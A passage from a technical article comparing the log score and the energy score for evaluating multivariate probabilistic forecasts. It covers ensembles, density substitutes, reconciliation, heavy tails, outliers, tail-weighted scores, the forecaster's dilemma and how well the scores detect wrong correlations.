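| Wind vector at one level | 2 | 0.26 | 0.002 |
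| Temperature at 4 points | 4 | 1.57 | 0.033 |
| Temperature at 9 points | 9 | 16.15 | 0.025 |
| Wind vector at 6 levels | 12 | 68.83 | 0.202 |

The correction removed almost all of the difference. It worked slightly less well at longer lead times, when the ensembles were further from a normal distribution. At day 5, the fair scores in the last row differed by 0.66 nats, while the ordinary scores differed by 55. For temperature at four points, the ordinary score ranked a two-day forecast with 12 members as worse than a six-day forecast with 100.

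Without the correction, the expected log score of the fitted Gaussian is best for ensembles with too much spread, whereas the standard energy score is best for ensembles with too little. In the earlier setting, where every standard deviation is s times the true one, the expected log score is best at s² = (m − 1)/(m − d − 2). For 10 members and two variables, that is s = 1.22, compared with 0.83 for the energy score. The fitted Gaussian's score also favours correlations that are too weak. If the true correlation between two variables is 0.9, the expected score is best, by the bias formula, at a correlation of about 0.79 with six members and 0.87 with twelve. The fair version is best at 0.9 in both cases.

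### Kernel density estimates

A kernel density estimate assumes less about the shape of the forecast. It centers a normal density of width h on each sample and averages them, so the estimated density at the outcome depends mostly on the samples within a few multiples of h.

With many variables, there are usually no samples near the outcome. Suppose the forecast and the truth both consist of d independent standard normal variables. The chance that a given sample lies within half a standard deviation of the outcome in every variable is 0.276 to the power d. Of 1,000 samples, on average about 76 are that close with two variables, and between one and two with five. With 24 variables, it would take about 26 trillion samples to expect one.

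The usual response is to widen the bumps, which blurs the forecast. For m samples of d variables, a common rule of thumb sets the bandwidth h to (4/((d + 2)m))^(1/(d+4)) standard deviations. With 1,000 samples, that is 0.32 for two variables and 0.73 for 24. Blurring alone then worsens a perfect forecast's logarithmic score by 0.004 nats with two variables and 0.96 with 24, and noise in the estimated density adds to this. The score also depends on which bandwidth the evaluator picks. Ziel and Berk likewise object that density approximations lose efficiency in higher dimensions and that the results depend crucially on the method.

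### Point masses and discrete outcomes

Some forecasts have no ordinary density even when the forecaster knows the distribution exactly. A rainfall forecast might give a 60% probability to a dry day and spread the other 40% over positive amounts. The log score still works if every forecaster scores a dry day by its probability and a wet day by the density at the observed amount. A dry day then scores −ln 0.6 = 0.51 nats. A purely continuous density gives a dry day probability zero, so its score is infinite when one occurs.

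When every component of the outcome is discrete, such as a count, the log score uses probabilities in place of densities and remains strictly proper. *Discrete forecast reconciliation* (2023) lists it with the Brier score (a squared error of the probabilities) and the spherical score as suitable for such forecasts. With samples, however, if we estimate the probability of a value by the share of ensemble members that take it, a value that no member takes gets an infinite score. A forecast of whether it will rain in each of the next 24 hours has 16.8 million possible outcomes, so even a large ensemble will miss most of them. The energy score needs no special treatment in any of these cases.

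### Quantities that must add up

Suppose a utility forecasts demand in two regions and in total. The total equals the sum of the regions, so the three numbers always lie on a plane in three-dimensional space. A forecast is coherent if it respects this constraint. Separate models for the three series usually produce an incoherent forecast, and reconciliation means adjusting it until it is coherent. We can then ask whether the adjustment improved the forecast.

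The log score isn't a reliable way to compare coherent forecasts with incoherent ones. Panagiotelis, Gamakumara and colleagues (2020) prove in *Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* that if the true distribution is coherent, the log score is improper with respect to the class of incoherent forecasts, meaning that some incoherent forecast gets a better expected score than the truth.

The proof constructs a forecast that scores better than the true distribution. Let b be a point's position on the plane and u its displacement from the plane. Under the true distribution, b has density f(b) and u is always 0, so the log score is −ln f(b) plus a constant. The rival forecast has the same density for b, but gives u an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation below 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.4. The density of u at 0 is then above 1, so the rival's score is lower than the truth's for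 every possible outcome. The difference is 3.69 nats for a standard deviation of 0.01, and it grows without limit as the standard deviation shrinks.

The comparison is meaningless because the two densities have different units, one per unit of area on the plane and the other per unit of volume. If the standard deviation of 0.01 is in gigawatts, converting everything to megawatts makes it 10, and the same incoherent forecast now scores 3.22 nats worse than the truth.

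Despite the theorem, the log score can still be used to compare coherent forecasts with each other. Panagiotelis and colleagues show that the score of the full set of series differs from the score of the regions alone by a constant that is the same for every forecast, so both give the same ranking. For normal forecasts, Wickramasuriya computes the score directly on the plane, replacing the determinant with the product of the non-zero eigenvalues and the inverse with the pseudo-inverse. This calculation ignores displacements off the plane, so it is safe only if all the forecasts lie on the same plane as the outcomes. It doesn't work for an ensemble with too few members, because each ensemble would define its own plane and the outcome would generally lie on none of them.

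The energy score remains proper for comparing coherent with incoherent forecasts because it needs no density. But its ranking of the forecasts can change depending on whether it includes the total as well as the regions. Panagiotelis and colleagues recommend including every series.

### Which models supply a density

Parametric statistical models, such as a regression with normal or t-distributed errors, have an explicit joint density. So do forecasts that combine a density for each variable with a copula density, whose product is the joint density. Among neural networks, mixture models output the parameters of a density. Autoregressive models predict each variable given the previous ones, and the joint density is the product of these conditional densities. Normalizing flows transform a simple distribution through invertible steps, so the change-of-variables formula gives the density. Evaluators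 can compute the log score of all these models exactly and draw samples to estimate the energy score.

Some forecasting methods produce only samples, including physical weather models, bootstrap methods that add past errors to a point forecast, and neural generators that turn random noise into a forecast in a single non-invertible pass. The energy score can be computed directly from these samples, but the log score requires one of the substitutes above.

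For other models, the density can be bounded or approximated. A variational autoencoder gives a lower bound on the log density, and therefore an upper bound on the log score. Many diffusion models allow the density to be computed numerically, but this takes many passes through the network for each outcome. A Bayesian model fitted by Markov chain Monte Carlo produces samples of its parameters. If the density given the parameters is explicit, averaging it over those samples estimates the forecast density without smoothing the forecast samples.

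## Heavy tails and extreme outcomes

A distribution has heavy tails if values far from its centre are much more likely than under a normal distribution with a similar middle. Insurance claims and flood sizes have heavy tails. Heavy tails make forecasts harder to evaluate because a single extreme outcome can dominate an average score, and a test set usually contains too few extremes to show which forecaster described them best.

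### How fast the scores grow

The table compares two bell-shaped forecasts of one variable, both centred on 0. One is a standard normal distribution and the other is a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails.

| Outcome | Log score, normal | Log score, t | CRPS, normal | CRPS, t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 2.70 | 1.45 | 1.37 |
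| 6 | 18.92 | 6.13 | 5.44 | 5.20 |
| 20 | 200.92 | 10.80 | 19.44 | 19.18 |

The normal density falls as exp(−y²/2), so its log score grows with the square of the outcome. The density of a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom falls as |y| to the power −(ν + 1), so its log score grows only as (ν + 1) ln |y|. With ν = 3, doubling a large outcome adds about 2.8 nats. Bolin and Wallin give the Laplace distribution as an intermediate case. Its density falls as exp(−|y|), so its log score grows linearly, as the CRPS does.

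The log score's sensitivity to outliers therefore depends on the forecast family. A forecaster who thinks extremes are possible can issue a heavy-tailed forecast, which in the table worsens the log score by only 0.08 nats when the outcome is 0. The CRPS of a distant outcome hardly depends on the family, since it is roughly the outcome's distance from the forecast mean minus half the mean distance between two forecast samples.

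With d variables, the log score of a Gaussian contains the distance term q/2, where q = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ). The multivariate t replaces this term with a logarithm:

LogS = constant + ½ ln det Σ + ((ν + d)/2) ln(1 + q/ν)

Here Σ is a scale matrix, and the constant depends only on ν and d. Because of the factor ν + d, the penalty for a distant outcome increases with the number of variables, but it still grows only logarithmically with distance.

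The multivariate t also assumes that variables tend to be extreme together, because a draw from it is a Gaussian vector multiplied by one random factor that all the variables share. The next table shows this for 24 variables. Each forecast is centred on 0 with an identity scale matrix, and each entry is the increase in score relative to an outcome in which every variable is 1 unit from the centre.

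| Outcome | Gaussian, log score | Multivariate t (ν = 3), log score | Independent t's (ν = 3), log score | Gaussian, energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variable at 6, the rest at 1 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| All variables at 3 | 96.0 | 28.3 | 52.7 | 8.6 |

The multivariate t distribution receives a lower penalty than independent t distributions when all the variables are extreme at once, but a higher penalty when only one is. A forecaster who chooses a heavy-tailed family for several variables is therefore also choosing which kind of extreme to expect.

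### Outcomes with zero density

If the forecast density is zero at the outcome, the log score is infinite. This can happen with any forecast that has a hard limit, such as a uniform distribution, a truncated normal, or a wind power forecast that stops at the farm's rated capacity when the meter reads slightly above it. One such case makes the forecaster's average score infinite, however many other cases there are and however good those forecasts were. If two forecasters each have one, their averages cannot be used to rank them, and a Diebold–Mariano test cannot be computed because some score differences are not finite.

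Dropping cases with an infinite logarithmic score favours the forecaster who produced them, because it removes the outcomes that the forecast ruled out. Capping the score makes it improper, because a forecaster can set the density to zero wherever the score would exceed the cap and move that probability to other outcomes.

A forecaster can avoid infinite log scores by mixing in a small share of a very broad density. A 1% share raises the log score by at most about 0.01 nats on any outcome. A standard normal forecast truncated at four standard deviations has an infinite score for an outcome at 4.5, but mixing in 1% of a standard Cauchy distribution lowers the score to 8.8 nats.

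Some infinite logarithmic scores arise only from rounding. In double-precision arithmetic, a normal density rounds to zero about 39 standard deviations from the mean. Computing the logarithm of the density directly avoids the problem. The energy score, by contrast, is finite for every outcome if the forecast has a finite moment of order β.

### Outliers in a test set

Suppose the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution. Forecast P matches this distribution exactly, and forecast Q has the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.2. The test set has 1,000 cases, and a faulty sensor replaces some of the outcomes with the value 20. The table shows how many faulty readings it takes, on average, for Q to rank first.

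| Score | Faulty readings needed |
|---|---|
| Log score | 1 |
| Energy score, β = 1.5 | 27 |
| Energy score, β = 1 (CRPS) | 44 |
| Energy score, β = 0.5 | 63 |

P's log score is better by 0.03 nats on average when the reading is correct, but worse by 61 nats when it is faulty. The corresponding differences in CRPS are 0.005 and 0.11.

Moving the faulty readings from 20 to 2,000 would raise P's deficit in log score to about 611,000 nats each but would leave the CRPS comparison almost unchanged. If X comes from one forecast and Z from the other, the triangle inequality gives

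| E‖X − y‖ − E‖Z − y‖ | ≤ E‖X − Z‖

The right-hand side does not depend on the outcome, so the difference between two forecasters' energy scores on one case is bounded, even though a single score can be arbitrarily large. The same holds for every β below 1. For β above 1, the difference can grow without limit if the forecasts have different means. Differences in log score can also stay bounded, for example between two t forecasts with the same degrees of freedom.

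The conclusion holds only if the reading is wrong. If the value of 20 was a real flood or price spike, both forecasts gave it a density below e⁻¹³⁹, and a user exposed to such events would want that case to dominate the comparison. No score can distinguish a faulty reading from a real extreme, so the evaluator has to check the data first.

The log score's large penalties can also help on clean data. In the simulation by Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen with a normal true distribution and 1,000 cases, the log score differed significantly between the Gumbel forecast and the better ones. They attribute this to its penalties for outliers, which make it more sensitive to the shape of a distribution.

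Bolin and Wallin call a score robust if, for every forecast, it stays bounded as the outcome moves away. They measure lack of robustness by the exponent with which the score grows with distance. For a normal forecast, this exponent is 2 for the log score and 1 for both the CRPS and the scaled CRPS. For the energy score it is β. None of these scores is robust. The log score of a t forecast is also unbounded, because it grows with the logarithm of the distance.

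Their example compares two models on two outcomes. On the first outcome, both models have the right mean, but the first model's standard deviation is 0.01 and the second's is 0.1. On the second outcome, both models miss by more than five standard deviations, the second by slightly less. The second model scores better under the CRPS (1.97 to 2.02) and the log score (6.38 to 6.42), while the first scores better under the scaled CRPS (1.70 to 2.09). But the scaled CRPS is no more robust than the CRPS under their definition, so the example illustrates the effect of differences in scale between cases more than the effect of outliers.

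Their definition also concerns the score itself, whereas rankings depend on score differences. Differences in the CRPS are less sensitive to extreme outcomes than the definition suggests.

Bolin and Wallin construct a score that meets the definition of robustness by replacing |x − y| in the CRPS with min(|x − y|, c), so that no error counts for more than c. This robust CRPS is proper. Because c is the same for every case, the score limits the effect of outliers that are large in absolute terms, but not of those that are large only relative to a narrow forecast. They know of no proper score that limits the second kind.

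Replacing ‖x − y‖ with the truncated distance min(‖x − y‖, c) gives a proper score for one variable, but not for two or more. A smooth bounded function such as 1 − exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2c²)) gives a proper score in any dimension.

### The moment condition and the choice of β

The energy score requires a finite moment of order β, which limits how heavy the tails can be. If the probability of exceeding a large x falls as x to the power −1/γ, where γ is the tail index, only moments of order below 1/γ are finite. The mean is therefore infinite if γ is 1 or more, and the variance is infinite if γ is ½ or more. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (Bladt and Øhlenschlæger, 2026) shows for Pareto forecasts that the average energy score converges to its expected value if β is below 1/γ for both the forecast and the truth. The usual normal approximation to its sampling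 error also requires β below 1/(2γ) for the truth, so for the CRPS, where β is 1, the outcomes must have finite variance. The log score needs neither condition.

These conditions apply to the average score of one forecast. Comparing two forecasts requires weaker conditions if β is at most 1, because the difference between their scores is bounded. The average difference then converges even if the outcomes have no mean. When the score is estimated from an ensemble, however, the variance of the estimated mean distance is finite only if the forecast has a finite moment of order 2β. For a forecast with a finite mean but infinite variance, the estimate at β = 1 therefore improves unusually slowly as the ensemble grows, and a smaller β helps.

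A smaller β also changes which errors the energy score detects best. The table shows the energy score's efficiency when one forecast is the true distribution and the other is the same distribution shifted slightly. Efficiency is the number of test cases needed to detect the shift with the log score, divided by the number needed with the energy score.

| β | Normal truth | Cauchy truth |
|---|---|---|
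| Close to 0 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

For the Cauchy distribution, the entry for β = 1 uses the integral form of the CRPS, which is finite although the distribution has no mean. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 requires about 6% more cases on normal data but about a third fewer on Cauchy data. As β approaches 0, the energy score, suitably shifted and divided by β, becomes a score based on the logarithm of distance. For a Cauchy forecast, that limit equals half the log score plus a constant.

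The main drawback of a small β is that the score no longer reflects losses proportional to the error. With β = 0.5, a point forecast that misses by 9 m/s scores only three times as badly as one that misses by 1 m/s. For a user whose losses are proportional to the error, β = 1 is the better choice if the first moments are finite.

### A limit on judging tails

Strict propriety does not guarantee that a forecast with the wrong tail scores clearly worse than the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, under any proper score, a forecast with a much heavier tail than the true distribution can score almost as well as it does.

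Let G be the truth and F a forecast with a heavier tail. Let H be a mixture that draws from F with a small probability λ and from G otherwise. Far enough out, nearly all of H's probability comes from F, so H has the tail of F however small λ is. On outcomes drawn from H itself, H must score at least as well as G on average, because the score is proper. So whatever H loses to G on the share 1 − λ of those outcomes that come from G, it must win back on the share λ that come from F. On that share, H cannot do better than F does. The expected loss of H when the truth is G is therefore at most

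λ/(1 − λ) × (the expected loss of G when the truth is F)

This shrinks to zero with λ.

The theorem requires the set of allowed forecasts to include such mixtures, and the expected scores to be finite. The energy score meets both conditions for distributions with a finite moment of order β, and its loss equals λ² times the divergence between F and G. For the log score, the result does not need finite expectations. The density of H is at least 1 − λ times that of G, so for any outcome its score is worse than G's by at most −ln(1 − λ).

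For example, suppose the truth is standard normal and the forecast H is a mixture of 99.9% standard normal and 0.1% standard Cauchy. H gives an outcome above 10 a probability of about 1 in 31,500, while the true probability is below 1 in 10²³. The expected loss from forecasting H instead of the truth is about 0.00013 nats under the log score and 0.0000001 under the CRPS. Over 1,000 cases, the expected log score loss adds up to 0.13 nats, a likelihood ratio of 1.14, which is almost no evidence against H.

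The log score does penalise some forecasts whose tails are too light. If the truth has infinite variance, every forecast with a normal tail has an infinite expected log score, while its expected CRPS is finite as long as the truth has a mean. But the log score barely penalises a forecast that follows the true tail out to a distant point and then decays exponentially. If the truth has a mean, this forecast's expected log score approaches that of the true distribution as the point moves outwards.

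The limit also applies to joint extremes. Brehmer and Strokorb include the coefficient of tail dependence, which describes how quickly the probability of two variables both being extreme falls as the threshold rises. Mixing a tiny share of a forecast whose extremes coincide into another forecast changes this coefficient completely but hardly changes the expected score. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) extends the theorem from single scores to classes of scores and argues that proper scores offer no benefit for assessing tail behaviour.

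This conclusion is strongest for properties defined only in the limit, such as the tail index. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users often care about less extreme properties, such as a high quantile or the average loss beyond it, and that scores handle these better. For example, a grid operator planning for a 1-in-100 calm needs an accurate forecast near that level, and a moderately large test set contains information about events that rare.

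### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that scoring forecasters only on cases with extreme outcomes is misleading, even though such cases have little influence on an ordinary average score. In its simulation, each outcome is the sum of a signal with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the signal and the noise distribution. The unconditional forecaster always issues a standard normal distribution. The extremist knows the signal but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The extreme cases are those with outcomes above 1.64, the top 5%.

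| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | Log score, all cases | CRPS, extreme cases | Log score, extreme cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 5.90 | 0.79 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases, under both scores.

Scoring only the cases with extreme outcomes is equivalent to multiplying the score by a weight w(y) that is 1 for extreme outcomes and 0 otherwise. If the true density is g, the expected weighted score is the integral of w(y)g(y)S(F, y). Up to a constant factor, this is the expected score when outcomes have a density proportional to w·g. Since S is proper, the best forecast is that density, which gives extreme outcomes probability 1. Any other weight that varies with the outcome distorts the forecast in the same way.

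Even an ideal forecaster looks bad on such a selection. In this simulation, when the outcome is 3, the perfect forecast has a mean of only 1 on average, because most of an extreme outcome is usually noise. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) also finds that sorting cases by outcome biases the evaluation, even of calibrated forecasts. Grouping cases by what the forecasters predicted does not cause this bias. The problem is worst when little is predictable, and it disappears in the simulation when the signal is strong.

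The same reversal occurs with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared models of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. For forecasts one quarter ahead, an autoregressive model whose coefficients and volatility change over time scored 0.83 to 1.04 nats better than one with a fixed variance. On the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, the simpler model scored 1.63 to 2.02 nats better.

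Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models*, fitted forecasts of UK wind speed with a CRPS that gave more weight to windier outcomes. On cases above the 90th percentile, their CRPS was 26% better than that of forecasts from a model fitted in the usual way. But the forecast probabilities of exceeding that threshold had an 18% worse Brier score, because the model predicted strong winds far too often.

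### Scores that emphasize the tail

A score can stress extremes and remain proper if the weight depends on the threshold instead of the outcome. The threshold-weighted CRPS puts a weight w(z) inside the integral that defines the CRPS:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − I(z))² dz

If w is 1 above a level r and 0 below it, this score is the ordinary CRPS after replacing every forecast value and outcome below r with r. Outcomes below r still affect the score, since a forecaster who gave a high probability to exceeding r gets a worse score whenever that doesn't happen. In the simulation above, with r = 1.64, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

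*Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) uses this idea to construct threshold-weighted versions of the energy score and the variogram score. The evaluator chooses a transformation, applies it to both the forecast samples and the outcome, and computes the usual score. For example, if only wind speeds above 10 m/s matter, the evaluator can raise every lower value to 10. The three-member ensemble (5, 4), (8, 8), (11, 12) then becomes (10, 10), (10, 10), (11, 12), the outcome (5, 12) becomes (10, 12), and the energy score is 1.17 m/s. Swapping the second site's values between the first and third members before the transformation lowers the score to 0.83 m/s.

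The transformation can also emphasize combinations of values that are moderate separately but harmful together, such as several successive days of rain that cause a flood. For the grid operator who needs a total of 10 m/s, the transformation could leave points with a lower total unchanged and move all others to one fixed point. The resulting score is proper for any fixed transformation, but not strictly proper if the transformation maps different outcomes to the same point.

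The log score has a similar variant, the censored likelihood score, which Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed in 2011. If the outcome is above r, the score is −ln f(y) as usual. If it is below, the score is minus the logarithm of the forecast probability of falling below r. A vector version uses a chosen region instead of the values above r, though computing the forecast probability of that region may need simulation. In the same example, the perfect forecaster scores 0.164, the unconditional one 0.204 and the extremist 2.205. A related score, the conditional likelihood, uses only the shape of the forecast above r and ignores the forecast probability of exceeding r.

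These weighted scores rank the forecasts correctly, but they don't necessarily make it easier to identify the better forecaster. If one of two forecasts is the truth, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the most powerful test between them uses the likelihood ratio, whose logarithm is the difference in total log score. A score that discards information about the middle of the distribution cannot give a more powerful test. In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues that compared a normal truth with a t forecast, Diebold–Mariano tests had much higher power with the ordinary log score than with weighted scores when the threshold lay far in the tail.

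They then built a case meant to favour weighted scores, with 100 observations and forecasts that differed only above zero. As the threshold rose, tests with the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood picked the right forecast more often when the true distribution had the lighter tail, but picked the wrong one more often when it had the heavier tail.

When no observation exceeds the threshold, a tail-weighted score depends only on the forecast probabilities of exceeding it, and the forecaster with the smaller probability scores better. If an event has a 1% chance in each of 100 independent cases, about 37% of such test sets contain no event. In those sets, a forecaster who calls the event impossible scores better than one who correctly gives it 1%. A tail-weighted score is therefore informative only if a reasonable number of observations exceed the threshold.

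### Checking and ranking tails directly

Tail calibration checks one forecaster rather than ranking several. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with two conditions at a threshold t. First, outcomes should exceed t as often as the forecasts predict on average. If the forecast probabilities add up to 20 exceedances in a year and 30 occur, the forecasts understate the risk. Second, the forecasts should describe the size of the exceedances correctly. Each outcome above t falls at some quantile level of its forecast distribution conditional on exceeding t, and these levels should be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

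Checking tail calibration focuses on extreme outcomes without creating the forecaster's dilemma, because the extremist forecaster fails the first condition. A forecast can pass an ordinary calibration check and still fail this one. Wessel and colleagues tested simple parametric models, neural networks that output distribution parameters, and generative models on UK wind speeds. None was tail calibrated, and more flexible models did no better. Changing the training loss improved calibration for strong winds but worsened it for ordinary winds.

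Tail calibration cannot replace a score, because a forecaster who issues the same long-run distribution every day can be perfectly tail calibrated without giving any warning of extreme events. The definition also covers only one variable, so a multivariate forecast must first be reduced to a single quantity, such as the total or the maximum.

Bladt and Øhlenschlæger return to proper scores but apply them to something narrower than the whole forecast. They take the k largest outcomes in the sample and divide each by the next largest one, the (k + 1)th. If the outcomes have a power-law tail with index γ, these ratios approximately follow a Pareto distribution, for which the probability of exceeding x is x to the power −1/γ. The evaluator then scores each candidate's Pareto distribution on the ratios. For a ratio x, the log score is

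ln γ + (1 + 1/γ) ln x

The γ with the best average score is the mean of ln x. This is the Hill estimator, a standard estimate of the tail index.

The theorem of Brehmer and Strokorb doesn't apply to the method because all the candidates are pure Pareto distributions. This excludes mixtures of two Pareto distributions with different indices, so no candidate can contain a heavy-tailed component with a tiny weight. However, the method assumes that the power law already holds at the chosen threshold.

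The method also needs a lot of data. If the true index is 1, a candidate with index 1.2 loses only 0.016 nats per ratio on average, and it takes about 450 ratios for that loss to reach twice its standard error. In simulations with candidates 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5, 1,000 outcomes were not enough to reliably identify the true value of 1. With 100,000 outcomes from a Fréchet distribution, the true value had the best log score every time. With a Burr distribution, which approaches a power law more slowly, it did so consistently only for small k.

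Bladt and Øhlenschlæger also applied the method to 1,340 injury claims from US car insurance. Indices of 0.8 and 1 tied for first, ahead of 1.3, 0.5 and 0.3. They caution that samples of this size may not always give a stable ranking. Their theory assumes that all outcomes come from one distribution, although the simulations gave similar results when the scale varied between cases. The method therefore suits choosing between models of claim sizes better than comparing daily weather forecasts, where the distribution changes with the weather. It also handles only one variable at a time.

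## Wrong correlations between the variables

Many forecasters doubt that the energy score can detect a forecast that gets each variable's distribution right but the dependence between the variables wrong. This doubt comes largely from Pinson and Tastu (2013), who found in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score* that even a forecast that ignores a perfect correlation between two variables scores only a few per cent worse than the true distribution. Ziel and Berk repeated their simulation and reached the opposite conclusion.

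### How much a wrong correlation changes the energy score

Pinson and Tastu took two normal variables with the same mean, the same variance and correlation ρ. They compared a perfect forecast, which was the true distribution, with forecasts that had the wrong mean, variance or correlation. They simulated 1,000 outcomes and scored each forecast with 1,000 samples. They then measured the relative change in the score, which is the difference between the average scores of the wrong and perfect forecasts, divided by the average score of the perfect forecast.

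Errors in the mean had by far the largest effect on the expected energy score. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the forecast puts both means one standard deviation too high, the score is 44% worse. If the true correlation is 0.8, forecasting 0.4 makes the score only 1.0% worse, and forecasting independence makes it 2.9% worse. Pinson and Tastu concluded that forecasters have little incentive to model the dependence at all, especially since overestimating a correlation worsens the score more than underestimating it by the same amount.

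The reason for the small percentages is that the energy score uses only distances, and the typical distance between two points depends weakly on correlation. Let h(ρ) be the mean length of a vector of two normal variables with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. It falls from 1.25 at ρ = 0 to 1.13 at ρ = 1, a drop of only 10%. If the forecast has correlation r, the expected loss is

√2 × [h((ρ + r)/2) − ½ h(ρ) − ½ h(r)]

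The loss therefore depends on how much the curve h bends between the two correlations, and h bends little unless one of them is close to 1 or −1.

Errors in the variance also worsen the expected energy score only slightly. Doubling every variance in the forecast worsens it by 3.5%, and halving every variance by 2.5%. These figures hold for any number of normal variables, including one, where the energy score is the CRPS. Forecasters do not usually consider the CRPS insensitive to the spread.

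### The cost of ignoring perfect dependence

Pinson and Tastu also derived a limit on the loss from assuming independence. Suppose all d variables always take the same value, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The forecast has the right distribution for each variable but treats them as independent. Three mean distances determine the result:

- Two draws from the truth differ by the same amount in every variable, so their distance is √d times the difference between two normal values. Its mean is 2σ√(d/π). The perfect forecast's expected score is half of that, σ√(d/π).
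- Two draws from the forecast are on average 2σ Γ((d+1)/2)/Γ(d/2) apart.
- The difference between a forecast draw and the outcome has variance (d + 1)σ² along the diagonal, where all variables are equal, and σ² in every other direction. Pinson and Tastu express its mean length with a hypergeometric function.

For two variables, the distance between a forecast draw and the outcome averages 1.743σ, and half the distance between two forecast draws averages 0.886σ. The expected energy score is the difference, 0.857σ, which is 7.4% worse than the perfect forecast's 0.798σ.

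The percentage rises with d but levels off. With many variables, the distance between a forecast draw and an outcome whose common value is y is close to √d × √(σ² + y²), because the independent errors average out. After division by σ√d, the mean distance to the outcome is 1.3545 and half the mean distance between draws is 1/√2 = 0.7071. The forecast's score is the difference, 0.6474, while the perfect forecast scores 1/√π = 0.5642. The limit is therefore 14.75%, consistent with Pinson and Tastu's statement that the curve stays below 15%.

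This limit applies to forecasts of independence but not to every wrong correlation. For two variables, forecasting a correlation of −1 when the true correlation is 1 gives an expected energy score 22% worse than the correct forecast's.

The log score has no such limit. If a forecast of two normal variables has the correct means and variances but ignores their correlation ρ, the expected loss is −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats. The table compares the two scores.

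| True correlation | Energy score, relative loss | Log score, loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 1.4% | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 2.9% | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 4.3% | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 6.8% | 1.96 |
| 1 | 7.4% | infinite |

As ρ approaches 1, the true distribution concentrates on a line, and the ratio of its density to that of the independent forecast grows without limit. The energy score gives little weight to differences at such small scales.

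### Why a small percentage can still be detectable

Ziel and Berk object that the relative change does not measure statistical significance, because it ignores how much the score difference varies from case to case. They therefore judge a score by the Diebold–Mariano statistic, the average score difference divided by its standard error.

The percentage also depends on an arbitrary baseline. Adding a term that depends only on the outcome doesn't affect comparisons between forecasters, but it changes the score in the denominator. If the true correlation is −0.8 and the forecast correlation is 0.3, the forecast's Dawid–Sebastiani score is about 170% worse than the true distribution's when both standard deviations are 1 m/s. Converting to km/h adds the same constant to both scores, which lowers the percentage to 27%.

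The energy score can detect a wrong correlation almost as quickly as the log score, even when the error changes it by only a small percentage. For example, if two standard normal variables are independent and a forecast gives them a correlation of 0.4, its expected energy score is 0.0047 worse than the correct forecast's 0.886, a difference of 0.5%. The difference between the two forecasts' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.025 across outcomes. For the log score, the mean difference is 0.103 nats and the standard deviation is 0.51. The ratio of mean to standard deviation is about 0.2 for both scores, so a Diebold–Mariano statistic of 2 takes about 100 cases with the log score and 110 with the energy score.

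Ziel and Berk replicated this with two normal variables, n = 512 cases and m = 16,384 samples per forecast, and got the same small percentages as Pinson and Tastu. With a true correlation of 0, the energy score's statistic reached about 4 when the forecast correlation was −0.5 or lower, or 0.4 or higher. The Dawid–Sebastiani score's statistic reached that level at −0.4 or lower, or 0.4 or higher. The two papers interpret the percentages differently, and Ziel and Berk have the better argument about whether a test set can reveal the wrong forecast.

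Pinson and Tastu's percentages still indicate how much a forecaster's reported average score will improve after modelling the dependence. The improvement will be very small, even when it is real and statistically clear.

### Errors of equal likelihood

Comparing a correlation error of 0.4 with a mean error of one standard deviation may be unfair, because the two errors may differ in size. Ziel and Berk's second study uses six wrong forecasts that are equally bad by expected log score. The truth is a pair of standard normal variables with correlation 0.71, and each forecast's expected log score is exactly ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 nats worse than the truth's. The table gives each forecast's expected loss under the energy score and the approximate Diebold–Mariano statistic that the exact log score would produce with the study's 256 cases.

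| Error in the forecast | Energy score, relative loss | Log score, Diebold–Mariano statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Both means too high by 0.77 | 27% | 6.7 |
| One mean too high by 0.32, the other too low by 0.32 | 7.1% | 6.7 |
| Variances 2.63 times too large | 7.3% | 9.0 |
| Variances 0.48 times the true ones | 2.7% | 5.1 |
| Correlation 0 | 2.1% | 7.8 |
| Correlation 0.89 | 0.4% | 4.7 |

The percentage changes in the energy score differ by a factor of more than 60 between errors that worsen the log score equally. The test statistics differ much less. In Ziel and Berk's simulations, with 8,192 samples per forecast and 64 repetitions, the average statistics ranged from about 3 to 8 for the energy score and from about 5 to 9 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score. The energy score detected every error, but with noticeably less power.

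Ziel and Berk did not test the exact log score in any of their studies, saying that forecasters rarely supply a joint density. This hardly matters in the studies with normal distributions, where the Dawid–Sebastiani score is equivalent to the log score and, with thousands of samples, the error in the estimated covariance matrix is negligible. It matters more in their third study, where the true distribution is not normal.

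### A peak at an unknown hour

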